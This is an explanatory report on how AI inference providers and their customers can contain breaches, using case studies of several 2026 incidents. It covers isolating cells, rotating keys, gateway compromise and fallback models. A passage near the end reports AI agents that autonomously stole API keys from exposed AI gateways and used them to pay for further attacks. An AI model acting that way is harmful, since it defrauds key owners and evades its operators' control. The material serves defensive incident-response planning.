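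People also took longer than machines in the two real outages. Alerts prompted Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the errors began, but it took another 21 minutes to reverse the change. The reversal then spread in about a minute. Google had released its faulty code with a "red button" to turn it off, but still needed about 25 minutes to get the button ready and roughly another 15 to roll it out. The restart then overloaded some of its larger regions. Neither outage was an intrusion, and engineers had to find the fault before they knew what to turn off, so these times are only a rough guide to how long a security team would take.

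A drill is most informative when something else is broken too. The organisers can disable the usual login system, make one approver unavailable or forbid using the control plane, because a real intruder may take away all three. Drills on live systems can cause an outage, so a provider might start with test accounts, then cut off a cell that serves only its own staff, and then a few customers who have agreed to take part.

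## Which customers can safely stay connected

A provider can cut off some customers and safely keep serving the rest if the intruder is confined to one side of a boundary, such as the one between two cells. The intruder must not control the boundary or be able to cross it through a shared component. The provider needs complete logs, stored where the intruder could not alter them, to show that these conditions hold.

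### How one attacker crossed four boundaries

*Zeabur August 2026 security incident* (Lin, 2026) describes how an attacker crossed four internal boundaries at the application host Zeabur on 27 August 2026. The attacker first exploited a flaw in a chat application that one customer had installed on a cluster (a group of machines managed as one) shared by many customers. The cluster's network allowed connections between customers' projects, so the attacker could reach a cache of routing information. Zeabur also kept old API keys in that cache, including an administrator's. With that key the attacker read the settings of an internal service, found a root key (one with unlimited rights) for Zeabur's Amazon account, and took control of the whole cluster.

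Zeabur's main database ran at a different cloud company and had no public entry point. But a scheduled cleanup job on the shared cluster had a private connection to it, with a password that let the job read more than it needed. The attacker made the first suspicious request at 02:34 UTC, was using the administrator's key by 02:36, and was in the database by 07:54. By 03:00, cutting off only the customer with the faulty chat application would have been too late.

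Zeabur was already retiring the shared clusters and the old keys. Attackers also got into systems that OpenCode and the inference provider NEAR AI had replaced or no longer promoted. A provider's list of shared components therefore has to include features it no longer sells but still runs.

### What inference customers share

Microsoft (2026) examined attacks on several kinds of AI system and found that each system held something that could help an attacker go further, such as keys for model providers, database passwords or customers' settings. Inference customers share many components that could also help an attacker, including the GPUs.

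To use a GPU efficiently, an inference server combines requests from several customers into a batch and runs them through the model together. One program has all their prompts in memory, so an intruder who can run code inside that program can access all of them.

An attacker gained this kind of access at NEAR AI, part of the NEAR Protocol blockchain project. The Block reports that the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, open-source software for running language models, to run code on one inference server. On 8 November the attacker could have read requests being processed there, including those in a confidential mode. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect a program's memory from the machine's owner, but it didn't help here because the attacker's code was running inside the protected environment.

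One compromised server can affect nearly every customer. If a router spreads requests at random over 100 servers, each server handles about 1% of them. But a customer that sends 100 requests has a 63% chance that at least one passed through the compromised server, and for a customer that sends 500 the chance is over 99%. Cutting off every customer that has used the server would therefore mean cutting off almost everyone. Keeping each customer on a few servers would limit the exposure, though some GPUs would then sit idle while others were busy.

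A server may also cache the intermediate values that a model computes for each token, which saves time when another prompt begins with the same words. If customers share this cache, anyone with an ordinary account can send a guess and time the response. An unusually fast response suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. This attack works only for text the attacker can guess, but an intruder running code on the server may be able to read the cache directly. If several cells share a cache, an intruder in one cell may be able to read the others' cached data without entering them. Giving each customer a separate cache removes the risk and probably slows responses only slightly, since most repeated text comes from a customer's own standard instructions.

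Model files can carry an attack from one customer to another because some file formats allow code to run when a server loads the model. Researchers at Wiz used this to break into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core in 2024. One of them, Hillai Ben-Sasson, told TechTarget that the team had accessed millions of confidential items, including models, datasets and code. The companies have since fixed the flaws, so the break-ins are poor evidence of how well they isolate customers today.

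However, newer cases show that isolation between customers still fails. At Railway in October 2026, several customers' software builds ran on the same virtual machine. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, the attacker partly escaped the file isolation and read files on the machine itself. At an inference provider, many customers may also use the same base model, so an intruder who can replace the master copy may change the answers in every cell that loads it.

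The files on Railway's machine included a credential for the build servers. The attacker tried it on various systems and failed at first. Railway had intended it only for tasks such as storing finished container images, but an internal workflow system also accepted it, according to iTnews. There the attacker found a copy of Railway's source code, which revealed a configuration mistake in the deployment system. That mistake led the attacker to a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' variables. A provider therefore has to test which systems accept each credential rather than rely on a list of its intended uses.

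Logging and monitoring tools collect information from every cell, so an intruder who reaches them may not need to enter the cells. NEAR AI's logs exposed two customers' API keys. At Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, the attacker came in through Grafana, a program for displaying measurements. The Block reports that the company had left a test copy open to the internet with its default administrator password. 24-ore's *Chainstack zbulon sulm kibernetik me agjentë të inteligjencës artificiale* adds that the attacker used Grafana's data connections to reach an internal server that required no login and had administrator rights over the whole cluster. The attacker got from the development environment to production in three days.

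Support tools also usually cover customers in every cell. People send support staff error messages, files and sometimes working keys, as Cursor's users did. An attached chatbot can also give attackers access to other companies' systems. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens from Drift, a marketing chatbot owned by Salesloft, to enter the Salesforce systems where hundreds of companies kept customer records. Cybernews' *Popular marketing chatbot abused by hackers to breach Google, Cloudflare taken offline* reports that Google told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in it or connected to it as potentially compromised. Cloudflare, one of the victims, disabled Drift and then disconnected all other outside tools from its Salesforce system.

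### Placement for availability can widen a breach

Many providers place each customer on more than one cell so that a breakdown doesn't interrupt service. If a provider has eight cells and assigns each customer a random pair, there are 28 possible pairs. If both cells in one pair fail, only the customers on that pair, 1 in 28 or 3.6%, lose all service.

An intruder in the same two cells could expose far more customers. Of the 28 pairs, 15 avoid both cells and 13 include at least one, so 46% of customers may have had data exposed. With random pairs, an intruder in just one cell would expose 25% of customers, twice the 12.5% that would be exposed if each customer had one fixed cell.

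| Placement | Exposed if an intruder enters one cell | Exposed if an intruder enters two cells | Without service if two cells fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed cell for each customer | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Random pair of cells | 25% | 46% | 3.6% |
| Four fixed pairs of cells | 25% | 25% if the two are a pair, otherwise 50% | 25% if the two are a pair, otherwise none |

Random pairs may also help an intruder spread. If paired cells copy data to each other, each cell in a random scheme needs connections to all seven others, while a cell in a fixed pair needs only one. A provider more worried about intruders than breakdowns might therefore choose fixed pairs and block all traffic between different pairs.

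The percentages assume that both cells hold the customer's data and keys. A provider could instead leave the second cell empty and load the customer's data from an encrypted backup when the first fails. An intrusion into one cell would then again expose 12.5%, but customers might wait minutes or hours for service to return.

Shutting down a breached cell doesn't protect everyone who used it. If each customer is assigned to two cells at random, every customer still has a working cell, so no one loses service as long as the other cells can handle the load. But the intruder may have stolen keys belonging to a quarter of the customers, and those keys would still work at the healthy cells. The provider has to revoke them even though those customers noticed no interruption.

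### What a clean log proves

Finding nothing in the healthy cells' logs is stronger evidence of safety when the logs were likely to record an intruder. Suppose investigators start with a 30% chance that the intruder crossed the boundary. A clean search lowers that chance to about 4% if the logs would have caught 90% of crossings, but only to about 18% if they would have caught half. In the earlier example, a customer facing 24 hours of doubt was better off disconnecting if the chance of a crossing was above 5%, so only the better logs would justify leaving that customer connected.

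A provider can estimate the detection rate by having its own staff cross the boundary in different ways and counting how many attempts appear in the logs. It should immediately send the logs to a separate account, where an administrator of the affected systems can't delete them, and number the entries so that any deletion is visible. The logs must also go back to the start of the intrusion. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that many Google Workspace subscriptions keep the relevant audit logs for six months by default. The intrusion that reached Vercel lasted about two months, but a longer one could have started before the oldest remaining logs.

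Zeabur had gaps in its records of cluster, network, database and cache activity, and its alerts didn't catch the intrusion. It learned of the attack about 24 hours in, when somebody reported a misused key. By early September the company had closed the routes it had found. According to Read and McCarthy, it reported another incident in October, though this doesn't mean the first attacker had stayed inside.

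### What six providers did

Vercel (2026) first contacted only a "limited subset" of customers whose environment variables the attacker had read, and its security bulletin mentions no shutdown. Northflank warned all its customers. It received an alert from Wiz at 11:43 UTC, told customers at 13:40 to replace their variables, and warned them at 13:58 that the attacker might have decrypted every variable. It could send these warnings within two and a quarter hours partly because it didn't first need to work out which customers to warn.

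Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, disclosed an intrusion on 30 October 2026 and took three products offline, but kept its money-laundering monitoring online under close watch, according to Cybernews' *Chainalysis cyberattack exposes usernames, password hashes, and authentication tokens*. At first it found no sign that the intruder had reached passwords or login tokens, but on 4 November it discovered that the attack had exposed live tokens for all users. TechRadar's *Chainalysis admits all users affected in major data breach* (2026) reports that the company also took down the monitoring product and the login page because of abnormal activity. If the products accepted the same tokens, taking only some of them offline gave little protection against someone who held a token.

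| Provider | Response | Reported outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | Paused its cloud service and later restored it | Attacker could have read requests on one server, took account details of about 100 users and accessed 18 AI agents | The Block |
| Northflank | Told all customers to replace every stored secret | Several customers reported misuse of AI keys, and the investigation was still open on 4 November | Northflank, Infobae |
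| Vercel | Contacted a limited group and mentioned no shutdown | A wider log search found a small number of further accounts | Vercel |
| Chainstack | Cut the intruder's access paths and kept serving customers | Customer services ran normally, but the breach exposed names, emails and password hashes | The Block |
| Salesloft | Took Drift offline for everyone | Attackers had already entered hundreds of customers' systems | Cybernews |
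| Chainalysis | Took some products offline, then more | Live login tokens for all users turned out to be exposed | Cybernews, TechRadar |

We can't tell from these outcomes what would have happened under a different response. Salesloft's shutdown of Drift looks ineffective at least partly because it came only in September, after thefts that had run from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce had already revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce on 20 August, according to Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Revoking them on 9 August might have prevented much of the theft, but taking the chatbot offline that day might not have, because that doesn't by itself cancel tokens that other companies' systems accept. Chainstack kept its service running, but its attacker read secrets in bulk on 31 October, the day the company detected the intrusion, and an earlier shutdown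 of the affected systems might have protected those secrets.

Comparing averages across more providers would not solve the problem. A provider that finds a serious intrusion is more likely to shut everything down, so full shutdowns will tend to accompany larger losses even if they help. The companies also measured most of these outcomes themselves, and some had better logs than others.

### Why first estimates change, and when to widen the cut

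Investigators usually start with one known sign of the attacker, such as an internet address or a misused account, and search for other activity that matches it. Vercel found more victims when it added new signs and searched more broadly for reads of customers' variables. The intruder may also have left by another route before anyone started looking. When a company says early on that it has "no evidence" of access, it often hasn't finished searching. Fireworks AI, for example, widened its account of what intruders had taken.

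Some first estimates of a breach's extent are too high. Trend Micro initially reported that the attacker in the Vercel breach had access for 22 months and that customers' secrets were exposed across the whole platform. It later corrected the duration to about two months and limited the exposure to teams whose access the attacker had compromised. Downward corrections probably get less attention than news that a breach has grown, so news coverage may exaggerate how often estimates rise.

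A count of victims may also be about right even when the list of them is wrong. After attackers stole data from RIBridges, a benefits system that Deloitte runs for Rhode Island, the state sent letters to nearly 650,000 people. TechTarget's *Rhode Island publishes RIBridges hack investigation details* reports later findings that about 114,000 of those people had not been affected, while another 107,000 had been affected but received no letter. The final total was 644,401, so the first count was off by only about 1%, but the state had missed one victim in six. An inference provider that relied on a list with similar errors would cut off many safe customers and leave many compromised ones connected.

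A provider can prepare for such errors by first cutting off everyone who depends on an affected component, whether or not investigators have found traces of the intruder in that customer's account. It should then widen the cut if any of these things happens:

- Investigators find the intruder, or a customer with unexplained activity, outside the cut.
- They find a credential on the affected side that works on the other side, and can't show that nobody misused it.
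- The logs that cover the boundary have a gap.
- The deadline for proving that the boundary held, perhaps two hours, passes without an answer.

The wider isolation should cover every system that the suspect component can reach. If an intruder in cell 3 could have copied a deployment credential that also works in cells 4 and 5, the provider isolates all three. If the credential works everywhere, the provider uses the whole-service level of its kill switch.

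Grafana Labs had to deal with a stolen credential of this sort in May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack* reports that malware in a software package had collected tokens from the company's automated workflows. Staff quickly replaced many of the tokens but missed one, which attackers used to download the company's code. A workflow that staff had judged unaffected turned out to be compromised. Replacing every token of the same type would have been more work, but it would not have depended on that judgment.

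Applied strictly, the rule could shut down an entire service because of one gap in a log. Sometimes the provider can remove the shared component instead of cutting off more customers, but this restores the boundary only if nobody has crossed it yet. Zeabur, for example, eventually cut the cleanup job's path to its database, which would have preserved that boundary if done before the attacker arrived. A provider could also disconnect a shared log collector and have each cell keep its own logs for a few hours.

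Random checks can help investigators decide whether the remaining customers should stay connected. If they closely examine n randomly chosen customers from this group and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that the intruder reached no more than about 3/n of the group. That limit is 5% after 60 clean checks and 1% after 300. The calculation assumes that each check would detect any past intrusion. Because Railway's attacker favoured customers with AI keys and many stored variables, investigators should also check every customer of that kind, since a random sample may include too few of them.

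### Who loses service and who hears first

The provider decides which customers count as affected. Because it loses revenue and goodwill when it cuts them off, it has a reason to believe a low estimate of how many there are. It may also want to telephone its largest customers first. An order agreed in writing before any incident makes both temptations easier to resist.

The order in which customers are contacted should depend on how much harm a delay would do. A small clinic whose requests contain patients' records may need a call before a large retailer that uses the same model to write product descriptions. Customers with valuable keys also need early notice because thieves have sometimes started using stolen keys within minutes, though a few hours' delay might not have mattered in Wiz's two cases.

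A provider can send all customers a general warning before it has a list of those affected. Zeabur sent its first notice on 28 August at 08:53 and a second at 17:03, because the first had not covered the full scope. For those eight hours, a customer left out of the first notice could reasonably think it was safe. A provider should state in its first message that the list isn't final.

General warnings also create work for customers who turn out to be unaffected. Braintrust recommended that all customers replace their organisation-level AI keys, although it had confirmed only one affected customer, according to Paganini. Railway gave all its users similar advice. If 1.85% of its workspaces is about 100,000, the advice also covered some 5.3 million workspaces whose variables nobody decrypted. Many of those were probably idle, and Railway didn't know the figure at the time. Its caution was reasonable,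 but a provider that gives such advice should explain which keys to replace first.

Customers also need access to logs so they can check for themselves. According to menow.fr, Northflank opened its audit logs to all customers, including those on free accounts, on 31 October, a day after it told them to replace their secrets. A customer without those logs had to rely on its AI suppliers' usage records or wait. Providers could give all customers temporary access to the relevant logs when they send the first warning.

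A partial shutdown can favour customers who pay more, even when the provider follows the technical evidence honestly. Customers with dedicated machines are easier to separate from an intruder, so they are more likely to keep their service, while small customers on shared machines lose theirs. The provider can reduce this inequality by reserving some clean capacity for customers whose end users would suffer most from an interruption. It should also tell customers who stay connected that an intruder is elsewhere in the service and which boundary it is relying on to protect them. They can then decide whether to leave, since some will have a good fallback and others none.

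## How a customer disconnects itself from a provider

A customer leaving a compromised provider should first revoke the credentials that give the provider access to the customer's systems. An intruder with those credentials can copy years of stored files, while live requests expose only what end users send from then on. Stopping live requests comes fourth in the order below, although many teams would do it first because requests are the most visible connection.

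| Step | What staff do | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revoke credentials issued to the provider | Disable the storage keys, accounts and cloud roles that the provider uses, and end any open sessions | An attempt to use each one fails |
| 2. Revoke secrets stored with the provider | Disable each secret at the company that issued it | The issuer rejects the old secret |
| 3. Stop data transfers | Pause uploads, log sharing and training jobs | No new files leave for the provider |
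| 4. Move request traffic | Switch applications to the fallback and block the provider's addresses | Network logs show no connections |
| 5. Quarantine files and packages | Move the provider's models, libraries and container images to where nothing can run them | No machine still loads them |
| 6. Preserve logs | Copy logs from the customer, the provider and the issuers to a separate account | Somebody opens the copies and finds the right dates |
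| 7. Ask for deletion | Send a written request that covers backups and caches | The provider confirms each item in writing |

If the provider finds an intruder on its inference servers, one of the customer's engineers should move the traffic while another revokes credentials. Somebody should also start exporting any logs that will soon expire, since the export can run in the background.

The breach at the data platform Qubole shows how little time a customer has for the first step. The intruder collected about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes, according to the security firm Sentra, cited in AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред*. Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii prin conturi AWS* (2026) adds that the intruder downloaded whatever the customers' roles allowed, including millions of files from one company. A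 team that spent its first half-hour moving a chat feature to another model would have left those credentials and files exposed.

Cloud roles grant access through temporary credentials. Removing the provider from a role's list of trusted accounts stops it from getting new credentials, but an intruder can keep using any already issued until they expire, possibly hours later. AndreyEx therefore advises Qubole's customers to end active sessions too. It also advises them to search their logs from 1 October, two weeks before the first known intrusion.

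### Why deleting a stored key does not revoke it

A model company such as OpenAI keeps a record of the keys it has issued and checks each request against that record. If a customer has stored one of those keys with another provider, deleting that provider's copy doesn't change OpenAI's record, so a thief who already has the key can keep using it.

Braintrust's customers faced this in May 2026, after a breach at the company probably exposed their keys to model providers. Braintrust found the intrusion on 4 May and emailed customers the next day. One customer was a confirmed victim, and three others reported suspicious spikes in AI usage, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

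Braintrust told customers to open its settings page, delete or revoke the old secret, enter a new one and check the timestamp. The timestamp shows only that the value stored at Braintrust has changed. A customer who followed only those instructions could see a new date beside every key while the old keys still worked at OpenAI or Anthropic.

After disabling a key on the issuer's site, staff should keep testing it until it has failed for some time, because revocation can take minutes to spread, as it did with Google's keys.

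### Planned and emergency rotation

In a planned rotation, staff issue a new key, install it, check that the application works and then revoke the old one. Nothing breaks if they have found every place that uses the key. In an emergency rotation they revoke the old key first and accept that applications will fail until the new one is in place.

Suppose a travel agency has 40 keys stored with a breached provider, six of them used in production. An engineer needs two minutes to revoke a key. Issuing, installing and checking a replacement takes 30 minutes for a production key and ten minutes for any other. The table gives exposure in key-hours, where one key-hour is one old key working for one hour.

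| Order | Last old key revoked after | Exposure | Production downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, then revoke, all 40, starting with production | 10 hours | 239 key-hours | None |
| Revoke all 40, starting with production, then replace the six | 1 hour 20 minutes | 27 key-hours | About 3 hours for each of six features |
| Revoke the other 34, then replace and revoke the six | 4 hours 20 minutes | 38 key-hours | None |
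| The same, with a second engineer working on the six from the start | 3 hours 12 minutes | 31 key-hours | None |

The agency should usually choose the last row. It gets almost all the benefit of revoking everything at once, and only tests, old experiments and the occasional report stop working. But one of the 34 keys may be more important than it is listed as being. For example, a key labelled "test" may run the invoices on the first of each month. Many issuers show when each key was last used, so the engineer can take a minute to look for such cases before starting.

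For a production key, revoking first replaces a risk of misuse with certain downtime. Both last as long as it takes to install the new key, so the length of time cancels out. If p is the chance that a thief is using the key during that time, m the hourly cost of misuse and o the hourly cost of downtime, revoking first is cheaper when

p × m > o

If a feature costs the agency $1,000 an hour when it is down and misuse costs at least $2,300 an hour, as in Wiz's two cases, revoking first makes sense when p is above about 43%. At the $125,000 an hour in Mandiant's case, p only has to be above 0.8%. If the issuer enforces a spending cap of $100 an hour, the bill alone never justifies the downtime.

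In Wiz's cases, a planned rotation on the first day would have been fast enough, but other thieves have acted within minutes, so a company shouldn't assume it will have that long.

The formula covers only the cost of misuse. A key that can open stored data or create other keys needs emergency rotation even if the potential bill is low, because the customer can't undo a theft. Planned rotation suits routine replacement. It also suits a precautionary warning if the key can only run models, has a low cap and shows no unusual use.

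After the OpenCode Console breach in October 2026, the security firm Safeguard advised users to create new keys before revoking the old ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). That order seems too slow for anyone who could already see unexplained charges, but it was reasonable for other users. Safeguard also warned that a key isn't safe just because nobody has misused it yet.

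Sometimes the issuer decides when a key stops working. Anthropic and Google blocked the OpenCode users' keys that they thought were compromised, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*. A company that had planned to replace its keys carefully that afternoon might have found its applications already down.

### Finding the company that was breached

Semana's *Hackeo a una herramienta de IA habría generado cobros* (2026) reports that one user saw spending alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before going to bed on the night of the OpenCode breach. OpenCode emailed the affected users only the next morning, and said they made up 1.4% of Console users.

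Someone who got only the OpenAI alert might reasonably have suspected a breach at OpenAI, but there was none. None of the nine platforms on Read and McCarthy's October list issued the keys that the OpenCode thieves used. So a customer may have to contact both the issuer, to stop the misuse, and the company that lost the key.

Three alerts on one night narrow the search, because few tools hold keys for all three companies. A single alert narrows it much less. If the same OpenAI key is stored in five tools, any of them could have leaked it, and the customer may have to treat every secret in all five as stolen. If each tool has its own key, the customer can tell immediately from the misused key which tool leaked it, and revoking that key breaks only that tool.

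A customer may also be the first to learn of a compromise. Trend Micro (2026) reports that in the Vercel breach, someone received an alert about a leaked credential before Vercel disclosed anything. A customer who receives a similar alert should revoke the key without waiting for the provider to acknowledge a problem.

### Quarantined files, logs and deletion

In the fifth step, staff should set aside every model, library and container image that arrived after the earliest date the intruder could have been inside the provider's systems, which may be weeks before the notice. They should compare each with a trusted copy from another source and keep the files, because a tampered one is evidence.

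Removing a bad package may not remove what it installed. The tampered Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace put startup scripts elsewhere on the machine, and these tried to reconnect to the attacker about once a minute. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) relays Cursor's advice to take a suspect machine off the network, run a repair script and rebuild the whole system if there is any doubt. Cursor also told users to use a different machine to replace every credential that had been on the suspect one.

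The customer saves logs before deletion because it may lose access to some of them when it closes its account. Key issuers often hold the most useful records, since their usage logs can show when a stolen key was first used somewhere unfamiliar.

Deleting data from the provider keeps it from an intruder who is still there or comes back, and intruders got into Fireworks AI twice in one month. But the customer may need that data to work out whom to warn. Notion deleted its files on 3 November, five days before it had the final list of what the intruders had taken. Fireworks AI could still produce the list, so the investigators must have had other evidence, but a customer can't count on such evidence existing.

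Copying the data before deleting it mostly resolves the conflict between preventing another theft and preserving evidence. Five terabytes take about 11 hours to download at a gigabit a second, which may be too long if an intruder still has access. If the customer still has the originals, it needs only a list of the files at the provider, with their sizes, dates and checksums (short fingerprints that show whether two files are identical), which takes minutes to make. It can then ask the provider to delete the data the same day and to keep its access logs. If the customer has no other copy, it has to weigh the risk of another theft against the loss of evidence, and its lawyers may insist on keeping material that a court could ask for.

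The request should list datasets, stored prompts, fine-tuned models, adapters, backups and caches by name. A request limited to what the contract allows the provider to keep would have missed Notion's transcripts.

### When the gateway is suspect

A gateway speeds up key rotation as well as disconnection, because an engineer can replace keys without changing the applications. If that reduces the time to install and check a production key from 30 minutes to five, one engineer at the travel agency can replace and revoke all six keys in 42 minutes instead of more than three hours.

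But intruders can get into the gateway too. In August 2026 Microsoft analysed the compromise of a LiteLLM gateway that its owner had exposed to the internet. The attacker ran code inside the gateway and collected the model providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the password to its database. The database held further provider details and virtual keys, which a gateway issues to its users so that they never handle the providers' keys. The attacker also left several ways to get back in.

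Some attackers now search for gateways automatically. Amazon captured the records of AI agents that had spent about a month, starting on 3 October 2026, stealing keys from exposed AI applications. The agents used the working keys to pay for more searching, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) reports that they prioritized gateways that could hold keys for several providers. The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not confirm that the agents had breached all of them.

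If an intruder may be in the gateway, staff can't trust its settings page, and changing a key there could make things worse. Microsoft describes an attack on RAGFlow, software that lets a model draw on a company's documents, in which the attacker altered the program to capture any provider key entered afterwards. The change could survive a restart. A customer who responded by entering new keys would have given them to the attacker. For the same reason, Braintrust's advice to enter new secrets on its settings page was safe only if Braintrust had already removed the intruder.

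A safer order is to work around the gateway:

1. From a machine with no connection to the gateway, revoke every provider key at its issuer, then the database password and any cloud credentials the gateway held.
2. Block the gateway's network traffic in both directions, but leave it running so that investigators can examine its memory.
3. Build a new gateway on a new machine, with a verified copy of the software and an empty database.
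4. Issue new provider keys and virtual keys, and enter them only in the new gateway.
5. Connect the applications to it, starting with those whose end users would suffer most from an interruption.

Every application behind the old gateway is down from the first step until the last. If a company needs one or two of them to keep running, it could give each a direct key with a low spending cap, provided the application's own machine is clean.

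Microsoft recommends giving each team a virtual key with its own spending limit. This reduces the damage if a team leaks its key, but a thief who takes the real provider key can bypass the gateway and its limits. The customer therefore also needs a spending cap at the provider. In Global Security Mag (2026), Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security firm BreachLock, recommends such caps and a separate key for each project.

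### What has to exist beforehand

A customer can cut off only the connections it knows about, so it should keep an inventory of them. For each connection, the inventory should record who owns it, who issued the credential, where copies of the credential are stored, what the connection can reach and what breaks without it. The customer should build the inventory from the issuers' consoles and its own cloud accounts, which list every key and role, because asking each team for a list will miss connections whose owners have left.

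The Qubole breach shows that an intruder can exploit a connection that a customer overlooked. Some of the roles that the intruder used were no longer in active use, according to Playtech, but they still trusted Qubole's account. BleepingComputer found no public statement from Qubole, so a former customer that waited for an announcement might never have checked for unused roles. A company could delete any vendor role that nobody has used for 90 days, since restoring one takes a few minutes.

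Two people who search separately can estimate how many connections they have both missed. Suppose one finds 32 and the other finds 30, with 24 on both lists, so that together they have found 38. The second person found 24 of the first person's 32, or 75%, so their 30 are probably about 75% of the total. That suggests there are 40 connections, with two still missing. The true total is likely to be higher, because a connection that is hard for one person to find is usually hard for the other.

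Copied keys are harder to list. Safeguard advised OpenCode's users to look in build systems, settings files and colleagues' laptops, and to include keys that other administrators had added. People also paste keys into AI chats and support tickets, which Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) advises against. Each copy is another place a thief can steal the key from, and an application may be using it that will stop working when the customer revokes the key.

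A customer that disconnects from a provider can still be connected to it through another vendor. A company that left Fireworks AI on 9 October but used Notion AI might still have had its staff's chats sent to Fireworks until Notion disconnected on 3 November. Exposure can also come through a vendor's web host. AI Stats, a small AI gateway, relied on Vercel. After Vercel's breach in April 2026, AI Stats replaced its own internal secrets but not its customers' keys. AI Stats' *Security Notice* (2026) recommended that all customers replace those keys themselves. The inventory should therefore list each vendor's own suppliers, and during an incident staff should ask every vendor that handles sensitive data whether it uses the breached provider.

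Narrowly limited keys reduce what an attacker can do through a connection the customer has forgotten. Cloudflare investigated a case in which attackers held a token that covered a whole account, with no limit on where or how often they could use it. Columbus Post reports that the attackers made about 400 requests for database copies in an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded. A limit of ten requests an hour would have blocked nearly all of them, and the eleventh could have triggered an alert.

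Alerts should cover vendors' credentials as well as employees'. In the Qubole breach, the intruder listed all the storage folders visible to the role in each account, then downloaded their contents. A vendor that normally reads one folder has little reason to list them all, so a single such request justifies calling the vendor. At an organisation with heavy or uneven use, such as METR, a theft can look like normal traffic unless each project's key has its own spending alert.

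The customer also needs a way to reach the provider and the issuers that doesn't depend on the provider's platform or on links in an email. After attackers stole data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, OpenAI warned its API customers to expect convincing fake messages, because the data included names, email addresses and account identifiers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered the attack on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its production services and later stopped using it altogether. It did not ask customers to replace their API keys, because Mixpanel had never held them. A company with an accurate inventory can rule out unnecessary work in the same way.

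A yearly exercise shows whether the inventory is right. KPMG recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. These help settle who decides what, but the team has to revoke keys to discover, for example, that a forgotten invoicing job uses the "test" key. It could choose one provider each year, give the on-call engineer a mock breach notice and have them carry out the first four steps on a quiet morning, with replacement keys ready in case a critical application fails. The exercise should also include an issuer the company rarely deals with, since the only person with a login there may be on holiday.

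## Keeping applications running while the provider is cut off

Once a customer has disconnected from its provider, its applications must either get answers from somewhere else or stop giving them. The table compares six fallbacks, and its times are rough estimates that assume staff have already prepared the fallback. Switching to a second provider without preparation can take days, because the customer has to agree a contract, obtain keys and adapt the application.

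| Fallback | Time to start | Running cost | Loss of quality | New security exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Seconds to minutes | Close to the normal bill, plus any reserved capacity | Often small, but hard to notice | Another company receives prompts and credentials |
| Smaller self-hosted model | Minutes if the machine is running, hours if not | Machines cost money while idle | Larger on difficult requests | The company has to secure the server itself |
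| Saved answers | Seconds | Very low | Covers only common questions, and answers go out of date | One person's details may reach another |
| Queue | Seconds | Low at first, then extra capacity to catch up | Normal answers, but late | Unsent prompts pile up in one place |
| Human staff | Minutes in working hours, longer at night | Highest for each answer | Slower, though often better on unusual cases | More people see private records |
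| Feature switched off | Seconds | Lost sales or extra manual work | Total | Almost none |

Queuing requests is easy, but clearing the backlog can take much longer than the outage itself. If requests wait for six hours and the company can then process 15% more than usual, it needs 40 hours to catch up.

A self-hosted model keeps prompts inside the company, but a team that sets one up in a hurry may leave it open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) cites research by the internet-scanning firm Censys that found thousands of publicly accessible copies of Ollama, a program for self-hosting models.

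After a breach, the fallback also has to be independent of the breached company. Some gateways choose automatically among several hosts of the same open-weight model and could send requests back to the breached host, so staff should block it by name. A company with a fine-tuned model needs its own copy from before the intrusion, because an intruder may have altered the provider's copy. If the company's copy is an adapter, it works only with the base model it was trained on, so the fallback provider must offer that model.

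### Notion's switch in June 2026

Notion moved its assistant away from Anthropic's models on 7 June 2026, during an outage rather than a breach. According to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for multiple models* (2026), the company began investigating errors at 03:31 UTC and reported them resolved at 04:28. At 04:25 Notion announced that it had disabled all Anthropic models and rerouted requests to other providers. Features specific to Anthropic stayed unavailable.

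Pulsetic's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models are experiencing degraded performance* (2026), a copy of Notion's status log, shows that Notion closed the incident after 18 minutes. *Notion restores access to Anthropic after service disruption* reports that Max Schoening, Notion's head of product, posted about twelve hours after the first notice that access was back. He didn't say when it had returned, so twelve hours is an upper limit on how long access was lost.

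Notion announced the switch 54 minutes after Anthropic started investigating and three minutes before Anthropic reported a fix. If Notion switched at about the time it said so, the switch spared users little of the outage. It did show that Notion could move requests to companies it already worked with. Notion didn't publish a comparison of answers before and after the switch, so outsiders can't tell how much quality its users lost.

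Many companies may have nowhere to move their requests. Wiz found that 42% of organisations using managed models, which a cloud company runs for its customers, depend on a single AI model. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) reports that the sample covered hundreds of thousands of cloud environments observed throughout 2025, and that Wiz regards its figures as lower bounds rather than a measure of global adoption.

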